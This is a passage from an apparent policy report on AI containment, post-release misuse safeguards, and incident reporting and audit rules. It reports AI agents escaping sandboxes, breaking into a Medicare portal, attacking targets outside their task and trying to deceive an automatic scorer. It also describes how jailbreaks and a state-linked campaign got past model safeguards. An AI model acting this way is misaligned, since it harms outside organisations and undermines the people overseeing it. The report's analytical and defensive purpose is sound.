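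The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). The institute had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. Because the targets were simulated, the attacks harmed nobody, and a shared protocol would have added nothing.

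This result also limits what can be concluded from OpenAI's own tests after July, in which Astra never tried to attack the surrounding security systems. The two sets of tests gave models different opportunities to misbehave, and a model that behaved perfectly in one often misbehaved in the other. Passing a behavioural test is therefore not enough reason for a developer to relax containment.

### Pauses and new rules

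After the attack, OpenAI moved high-risk work into stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network isolation, so that a model could not get out if only one layer failed. It extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluation, and began to define who can pause an activity and who can approve restarting it. Its two-week training pause in August was also partly a response to the attack. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

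OpenAI's measures did not prevent another escape. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool-using operation of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. OpenAI decided to stop much more readily than in June, but its condition for restarting is weak because the company itself decides when it is confident enough.

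OpenAI has proposed that developers produce a safety case, or at least structured safety documentation, before a frontier training run continues. Such a rule could strengthen this condition. The evaluation team would have had to argue before the restart on 7 July that the agents could no longer leave the sandbox, and a reviewer who asked about the message board would have found a gap in that argument. The rule helps only if the reviewer is independent enough to refuse approval.

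### The scientists' letter and LeCun's objection

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for common containment rules. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they want organisations that develop or test models capable of cyberattacks to adopt strict containment immediately, starting with air gaps and independent oversight. They also want an international body to set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious incidents, which would eventually become public.

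The letter has no legal force and calls for governments and experts to help design the body. Toby Walsh, who signed it, says in Arab 48's *علماء يقترحون رقابة دولية لتوثيق إخفاقات خروج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة* (2026) that basic measures, such as separating the test environment and reducing permissions, could have prevented some of the breaches. He adds that countries can cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

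Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign. In an interview with Fortune, reported by Constantin in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (2026), he blamed the rogue agents on leaky sandboxes. He regards the incidents mainly as engineering failures, not as evidence of an existential danger to humanity.

Much of the evidence supports LeCun's view that the incidents were engineering failures. OpenAI left a route to the internet open and overruled its own alarm, and Anthropic misconfigured its tests. The letter partly supports this view too. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes it as describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But engineering standards are meant to prevent such failures, so LeCun's diagnosis supports the containment rules, whatever he thinks of the proposed body.

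Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objects in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’* to calling an agent reckless, because the developer chose its incentives, tests and containment. She proposes placing duties on companies, including testing obligations and liability for foreseeable harm.

LeCun's reading is less convincing if he means that ordinary good practice will be enough from now on. The strength a sandbox needs depends on the model inside it. OpenAI repaired its package service on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July the agents had got through a different flaw. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* expects robust containment to take years because models are improving much faster than computer security. The letter therefore calls for research into safer models as well as better barriers. The incidents are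 weak evidence for or against a danger to humanity's existence. The agents ignored the limits of their task and tried to deceive an automatic scorer, but they did so for a test score.

### What isolation costs

OpenAI allowed access to the package service because agents needed software to do their work. Behind an air gap, staff have to predict what each task requires and copy it in. If they miss something, the task may become impossible, and impossible tasks first led agents to probe the sandbox. Both tasks that started the trouble in May depended on files the agents could not reach. Isolation therefore requires staff to prepare tasks more carefully, which slows research. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way.

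Isolation also makes some tests less realistic. A developer cannot fully learn how an agent behaves on the open internet by testing it on stored copies of web pages. Simulated targets, like those of the UK institute, restore some realism, but someone has to build them, and a model may detect that they are artificial.

Leaving the safeguards on during tests would reduce the danger, but the tests would not measure what the model can do without them. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attacks on surrounding infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers use. Developers can learn little from those results about what a thief could do with a stolen copy, so they still need to test the unprotected model somewhere.

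Isolation has the fewest drawbacks in cyber evaluations, where the developer can usually supply the target software. These are also the tests in which a model with an internet connection can do the most damage, so an air gap is a reasonable starting rule. For agents that have to search the web, OpenAI now allows live access only case by case and limits high-risk work to a service that stores copies of pages. The scientists' letter also acknowledges that some models need outside connections to do useful work, and proposes common practices for allowing them.

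## Preventing misuse after release

A released model cannot be air-gapped, because customers need access to it. The developer instead has to decide what the model will help with, and for whom. The same question about a software flaw could come from a hospital's security team or from someone who wants to shut the hospital down. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between use and misuse. Filtering out virology, for example, might obstruct a bioterrorist but could also obstruct students and scientists trying to fight disease.

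### From the request to the answer

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's safeguards in enough detail to trace a request through them, such as one asking Astra to find an unknown flaw in a hospital's software and build a working attack on it.

The first safeguard limits what the account can do. OpenAI reserves its most sensitive cyber and biological functions for vetted people and organisations, and it restricts access for high-risk entities and jurisdictions. This user has an ordinary account, so all the model's restrictions apply.

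The request then reaches the model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse such tasks, though a jailbreak can sometimes overcome this training. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter setting in which it also refuses most dual-use requests, which could serve either defence or attack.

Automated classifiers check the conversation separately. A fast classifier detects whether the subject is biology or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model, trained to check the answer against OpenAI's rules, can block it. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns of activity inside Astra as it writes. If these patterns suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text until another check is complete.

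The user may instead split the attack into many innocent-looking questions and spread them over several sessions, so OpenAI also looks at an account's behaviour over time, such as repeated attempts to combine software flaws into an attack. It can respond with closer monitoring, stricter settings, suspension or a ban. A company that has built a product on Astra can attach an identifier to each of its users, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

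### Vetted access to Astra's cyber functions

In a staged release, the developer first gives a model to a few users, then widens access as it learns how they use it. OpenAI staged Astra's release by function as well as by date because the model had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the ordinary version helps with defensive tasks, such as checking code for security, but does not create exploits (working attacks on software flaws). Fortune (2026) reports that only certain partners received the most advanced cyber capabilities.

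OpenAI controls this access through a programme called Daybreak. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals verify their identity. Members who do not turn on stronger account security get only the standard version. The Daybreak Blue level places fewer restrictions on members' defensive work. Daybreak Red offers partners models that OpenAI has trained specially to find flaws and test attacks on them (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*).

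The difference between the levels is large. In OpenAI's tests, standard Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit, which shows that a flaw is real, while Astra with Daybreak Blue completed 92%. For cyber red-teaming, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests.

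These figures also show how the restrictions hinder defenders, who often need a proof of concept to decide which flaw to fix first. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI expected some of these refusals to continue with Astra and warned that its safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse. Vetting reduces this problem but makes vetted accounts worth stealing. OpenAI's threat model includes compromised accounts, and members of the programme are still monitored.

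### How well the safeguards hold

The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests on the models alone, without classifiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested the models with safeguards in place.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses jailbreak prompts, severe biological risk | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Refuses jailbreak prompts, cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% |
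| SecureBio: refuses requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: answers harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The jailbreak tests exaggerate the improvement because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models. SecureBio's results are more modest. Astra still gave a substantive answer to about one in six requests that it should have refused, though such answers can vary greatly in how dangerous they are. It also refused more harmless requests than its predecessor did.

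Attackers can try more than once, which makes even a high refusal rate less reassuring. If a model refuses each hostile prompt with probability 0.915 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Now suppose a classifier catches nine in ten of the answers that get past the model. The chance of success per attempt falls from 8.5% to 0.85%, and the chance over ten attempts falls to about 8%. This gain depends on the two safeguards failing on different prompts. If the same trick defeats both, the classifier adds nothing. OpenAI therefore trains Astra's biological refusals separately from the classifiers. Account bans also reduce the overall chance of success by limiting the number of attempts.

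Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own testers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules, found additional ways to obtain help with exploits, and the company introduced countermeasures. OpenAI thinks any model of this kind will likely have some jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

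### An espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a determined group got past the safeguards. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into carrying out 80–90% of an intrusion, from scouting the target to preparing stolen data. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

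Anthropic banned the accounts used in the attack, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. It also added new classifiers. The model's refusals had failed to prevent the attack, and monitoring detected it only after it had begun. But a developer without monitoring might never have noticed it. Most public information about the case comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that its monitoring worked.

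Such cases are a small part of the total. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they coordinated their tools rather than for their technical skill. The number of bans does not measure how many offenders the company missed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers later operations in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the cyberattacks as cheaper rather than new.

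### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological misuse is harder to study from account records, because serious attempts are rare and a conversation doesn't show what the user could do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. Researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was one that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells.

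The study randomly assigned 153 people to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

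The main measure was whether participants could grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

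So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, at the observed rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues chose an analysis that combined the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

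AI made a much larger difference on computer-based biology tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models answered difficult biology questions and completed computer tasks 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

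Success on written tests can therefore overstate what a novice will achieve in a laboratory. But the trial is weak evidence about present danger, because the models are more than a year old, the organisers supplied the materials and equipment, and none of the participants was an expert. A repeat with current models would be more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters considered an outbreak caused by people twice as likely if such a repeat showed a fivefold improvement.

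### Protecting the parameters from theft

Account checks, classifiers and bans do not work on a stolen copy of a model. OpenAI says it protects Astra's parameters by encrypting saved copies, restricting who can open them, monitoring for attempts to move them out and running a programme against threats from its own staff.

Limiting outgoing network traffic can make a model harder to steal because the files are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. If a compromised machine could send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying the model would take nearly six weeks, which would give the security team time to notice. An insider could copy it to a storage drive much faster, so developers need physical and personnel security too.

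Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. OpenAI, for example, keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. Vetting users also gives no protection if they receive the model's parameters, which they can pass on. Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and according to Bernardi and colleagues it appeared online within a week.

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. Account monitoring helps guard against this, so it protects the model as well as the public. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists unauthorised distillation among the misuse the company disrupted, including one case that involved its most advanced class of models.

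### Why open-weight models limit these measures

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can obtain them without stealing them. The only protections left are those trained into the model, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that small teams can remove some of these cheaply. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model makes misuse harder, but the developer has to do it before release.

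The latest estimates put the best open-weight models about four months behind closed ones in general, and four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Astra came out in September 2026. If the cyber estimate holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities could appear between January and April 2027, and anyone could download it without going through OpenAI's vetting. These estimates summarise performance across many tests, so the gap on any one dangerous ability may be longer or shorter.

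Restricting only closed models may therefore delay wide access by just a few months. That delay can still help in cybersecurity, where vetted defenders can use the closed model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equivalent. It helps less against biological weapons, because stockpiling vaccines or improving hospital ventilation takes much longer than issuing a software update.

Shared rules could lengthen the delay if they applied to open-weight developers in several countries, but those developers would have to give up valuable benefits of open release. Open release encourages innovation, spreads decision-making power, counters market concentration and lets outsiders examine a model closely. A hospital in a poor country can adapt an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, without sending patients' data to a foreign company or depending on that company's prices. Bernardi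 and colleagues accept these benefits but also point to harms that have already occurred, including fake intimate images of real people and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

Some closed models also lack strong safeguards. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) consulted small and medium-sized AI companies for *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*. The companies commonly reported that harmful uses of their technology were rarely a top priority, and they felt much less equipped than the major developers to deal with them. An attacker can choose the weakest available system, so strict safeguards at one company may mainly redirect misuse to others. The paper calls for governments to coordinate internationally so that minimum standards apply to all developers.

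### Preparing society's defences

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society should also prepare for dangerous abilities to become widely available. Their framework covers steps to discourage a harmful use, stop it from succeeding and repair the damage if it succeeds. For an attack on a hospital's computers, these steps might include cooperation between countries to prosecute attackers, better detection of intruders, and backup systems that keep the wards running. Such measures work whether the attacker used a closed model, an open-weight one or no AI at all.

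In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help for people who protect essential services around the world. A small hospital with access to a good model may still lack the staff to install software fixes, so the training may matter as much as the model.

Better defences make open release safer, but they do not determine when a particular model is safe to publish. A developer can publish a model in a day and cannot take it back, while hospitals may need years to prepare. Bernardi and colleagues therefore present adaptation as a complement to restrictions on models, not a replacement.

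### The precedent of DNA-synthesis screening

Someone who gets dangerous biological instructions from a model still needs physical materials, often including custom-made DNA. Companies that sell this DNA have screened customers and orders for years, which makes their screening the closest precedent for a shared protocol against AI misuse.

Companies in several countries follow a common screening protocol as members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009. They verify each customer's identity and compare the ordered sequence with those of regulated pathogens and toxins. If there is a match, an expert reviews the order, and the company can ask about its purpose, refuse it or alert the authorities. An AI developer's identity checks, classifiers and account reviews perform similar functions.

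The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. This is wide coverage for a voluntary protocol, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen properly. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sent them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The novice trial suggests that turning fragments into a virus takes considerable skill, but the suppliers evidently failed to recognise what they were sending.

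Benchtop DNA synthesizers leave another gap because they let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. A manufacturer that doesn't build screening into the machine loses control over how it is used, much as the developer of an open-weight model loses control over the model.

Screening also depends on recognising sequences that resemble known dangers, but AI can design proteins that look different and may work similarly. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that such designs had got past screening software. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a repair, and the updated tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This shows how a shared system can turn one discovery into better protection at several companies.

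Later models may need further repairs. SecureBio tested how well a version of Astra without biological refusals could plan to evade screening. Its average score was close to GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.728 versus 0.726), but it gave the first answer SecureBio had seen earn full marks for both the strategy and its success against the screening test. Experts questioned the answer's efficiency and reliability, so it is uncertain whether it would work in practice.

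No study appears to have measured how many biological attacks DNA screening has prevented. Researchers can place test orders to measure how often suppliers catch a dangerous sequence, but a would-be attacker who gives up because of the checks usually leaves no record. Biological attacks are also too rare for researchers to learn much by comparing their number before and after screening began.

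## Reporting incidents and checking compliance

When a sandbox or a safeguard fails, other developers and governments can prepare for the same failure only if they hear about it. An incident reporting protocol sets out what a developer has to disclose, to whom and how soon. Reporting works only if the developer notices the failure and describes it honestly, so outsiders also need ways to check what the developer does.

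### What counts as an incident

The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) quotes the OECD's broad definition of an AI incident. The definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. For example, if a faulty dispatch system sends an ambulance to the wrong address and the patient dies, the death counts as part of the incident.

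A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as an agent escaping from its sandbox but finding nothing it can attack. Near misses are usually more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses, which is why aviation collects reports of them. The EU's code for general-purpose AI, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, mentions near misses only as something to include in the report of a serious incident they may be connected to, so under this part of the code a developer with no serious incidents would have nothing to report, however many near misses its models had.

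California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning certain dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
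- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Only the last kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed, and it excludes behaviour in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The law will usually not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's hack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed the law, called this a mistake.

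A narrow definition of reportable incidents saves developers paperwork and keeps trivial reports from overwhelming regulators. But California's legislature justified the reporting duty as a way to inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", and a list made up mostly of deaths and injuries gives little warning of emerging risks.

### From discovery to publication

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. The table compares both laws with the EU code. Its New York entries come from the summary in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

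| | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers that have signed the code | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if they develop, deploy or operate the model in New York |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
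| Starting point | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
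| Publication | No duty to publish incident reports | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 |

The EU code gives developers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death. They have 15 days to report serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights. The limit may be shorter for a breach than for a death because a breach can still be spreading while the developer investigates it.

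In California, an incident report includes the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Reporting under the EU code is much more detailed and happens in stages. The initial report covers the harm, the people affected, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer notes anything it doesn't yet know, updates the report at least every four weeks, and submits a final version with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

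Developers may worry that a report will be used against them. Under the EU code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this to European data-breach rules, under which a report does not automatically lead to sanctions, but says it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice. Both American laws keep individual reports out of public records. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A summary can show the public how common certain failures are, but another developer may need technical details that anonymising removes.

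None of the three sets of rules requires anyone to tell the country where the harm occurred. California's officials may pass a report to the state's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but foreign governments are not on the list. New York's office may share reports with other government bodies. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to cooperate closely with other jurisdictions, but the code's reporting rules do not require this. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 links only those two countries, so it would not have helped Australia.

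### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes the agent as an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models.

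The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. The breach took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia.

OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post relaying the company's account, reports that OpenAI found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier runs after the Hugging Face attack. The Australian documents show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach.

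Suppose that each of the three deadlines had applied and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the latest possible date:

| Rule | Deadline | Delay of the email beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 days |
| EU code, 5 days for a serious cyber breach | 17 August | 24 days |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 days |

OpenAI would have missed all three. But the RAISE Act was not yet in force, and SB 53 almost certainly would not have covered a breach that injured nobody. The EU code might have covered the breach if it counted as serious, but the report would have gone to the EU, not the Australian government.

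Even a stricter deadline would have removed only part of the delay:

84 days = 55 days before discovery + 29 days after discovery

Australia would have heard on day 58 under the 72-hour rule and on day 70 under California's rule. Even if reports had been due within an hour of discovery, Services Australia would still have been unaware for 55 days and unable to repair a flaw that others could also have found.

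A deadline that starts at discovery can also discourage a developer from looking for incidents. If it never reviews its old runs, it has no deadline for reporting the incidents it might have found in them. New York's wording partly addresses this, because a developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision once it has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, but the deadline still doesn't start until it has those facts.

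Counting the five days from the incident itself would give developers a strong reason to monitor their models. In this case, the deadline would have passed on 23 June, seven weeks before OpenAI knew of the breach. But this rule could also punish a developer with good monitoring for an incident it could not reasonably have found. A separate duty to monitor seems fairer. Developers could be required to review their agents' activity every week and report a breach within five days of discovering it. Authorities would then learn of a breach within 12 days of it happening, provided the review caught it.

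OpenAI now supports part of this. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That description fits the Medicare breach fairly well. Unless California also widens its definition of a critical safety incident, developers could find such a breach and still not have to report it.

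The 29-day delay between discovery and notice had a different cause. OpenAI said it had aimed to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The EU code's staged reports are designed for this situation. Under the code's schedule, an initial report on 17 August would have needed an update by 14 September, four days after OpenAI gave its first notice.

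The Australian government also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody dealt with the email for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had not detected the breach, according to the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). An international protocol would therefore need to give developers a contact in each country who is on duty at all hours and knows whom to alert.

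### Four ways to check compliance

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and prohibits materially false statements about whether they do. These developers have annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most about 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Because the penalties are this low, SB 53's effect depends largely on whether violations become known.

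Reviewing documents is the cheapest way to check compliance. An auditor compares the developer's framework with its test results, safety cases, incident records and minutes of decisions. The auditor needs the complete versions, because developers can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish. Signatories of the EU code must keep such records and give them to the AI Office on request. An auditor cannot learn from documents about an event that nobody recorded, and the documents may describe a system as its designers believe it works. Before the Hugging Face attack, for example, a reviewer might have read that OpenAI's test environment was isolated, because the company believed it was.

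In model testing, evaluators examine the model itself. To test a model well, they need access before release, a version with the safeguards switched off, enough computing power for many runs and, ideally, the model's written reasoning. Testing can show that a model has a dangerous ability or that a safeguard fails, but it reveals little about how the company handles its other models. For example, the agent that entered the Medicare portal lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so even thorough tests of a released version would not have shown what it was doing.

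Inspecting internal systems fills some of that gap. Inspectors need to see access logs, network settings and account permissions, and to question staff. With these, they could have found the shared login that let OpenAI's supposedly separate agents communicate. An inspection covers only the systems and dates examined, and advance notice gives a developer time to fix or hide problems. Inspectors who can see how a company protects its model are also useful targets for anyone who wants to steal it.

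An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, follows its decisions as they happen and can ask for evidence while it is fresh. They might have challenged the decision in June 2026 to let OpenAI's cyber evaluation continue after a monitoring alert. But embedded evaluators can see only what the company shows them, and nobody can personally follow billions of runs. They may also grow reluctant to criticise people they work with every day. The terms of their contract matter as much as working inside the company. When METR and Redwood investigated the July attack, for example, OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

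Employees may know about problems that none of these checks would uncover. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at the companies it covers, but the RAISE Act does not. The experts who led drafting of the EU chapter recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel that lets whistleblowers stay anonymous.

The EU code also calls for outside evaluators, not just a developer's own tests. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes this as an answer to concerns that companies assess their own work. An evaluator counts as independent only if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A single modest fee probably does not make an evaluator dependent, but one that earns most of its income from two or three developers has good reason to keep them satisfied.

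### Government institutes and their joint tests

AI security institutes avoid this problem because governments fund them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* attributes their usefulness to combining technical staff, government authority and the ability to bring experts together. The UK institute recruited specialists from leading developers by seeking them out and paying unusually high salaries for government work. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter contrast this recruitment with that of the AI Office, and wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Former employees of developers know where problems are likely to be, but they may be testing the work of friends or a future employer.

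The UK institute has no regulation to enforce, so it cannot compel a company to hand over a model. Access can also depend on another government. The United States temporarily blocked the UK institute's early access to models and lifted the block in October 2026. Without early access, an institute can test a model only after release, when customers are already using it and the institute's findings can no longer affect whether or how the developer releases it. A shared protocol could set which institutes receive a model, how long before release, and on what grounds a government may refuse access. National security would remain an obvious ground, particularly for models with strong cyber abilities.

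The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links institutes from several countries. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its first joint test that year, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, performance in several languages and a tendency to make up facts when working from a supplied text. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. Later exercises tested models in more languages and then tested agents.

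Such exercises make it easier for one country to rely on another's results. If two institutes give the same model different scores, they have to find out whether the prompt, the scoring or the software around the model caused the difference. An institute that lacks the money to test every model could then accept a partner's work. But the first exercise used an open-weight model that every participant could download, so it did not show whether a company would give several governments access to an unreleased model. It also did not check whether a developer followed its own procedures.

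### Audit laws in Illinois and California

States can also require companies to allow audits by private auditors. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, contained a section on third-party audits, but California's governor vetoed it, and SB 53 left audits out. In February 2026, Wiener predicted that audit provisions could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 does require large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, even if none did.

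Illinois has since imposed an audit duty, and California has provided for a registry of AI auditors. A duty creates demand for audits, including at companies that would never have volunteered, while a registry helps customers and officials find out who offers them. A registry can also let a state remove auditors who do poor work, provided that somebody checks the work. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements its frontier law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. The external auditors that companies agreed to in the White House accord could draw on the same small pool of specialists.

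Neither a duty nor a registry alone prevents developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Developers can then favour the firm that asks the fewest questions, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

### The Gujarat experiment

Pollution control offers unusually good evidence on this problem. Some industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to commission regular audits from private firms that the plants chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested an alternative with 473 plants.

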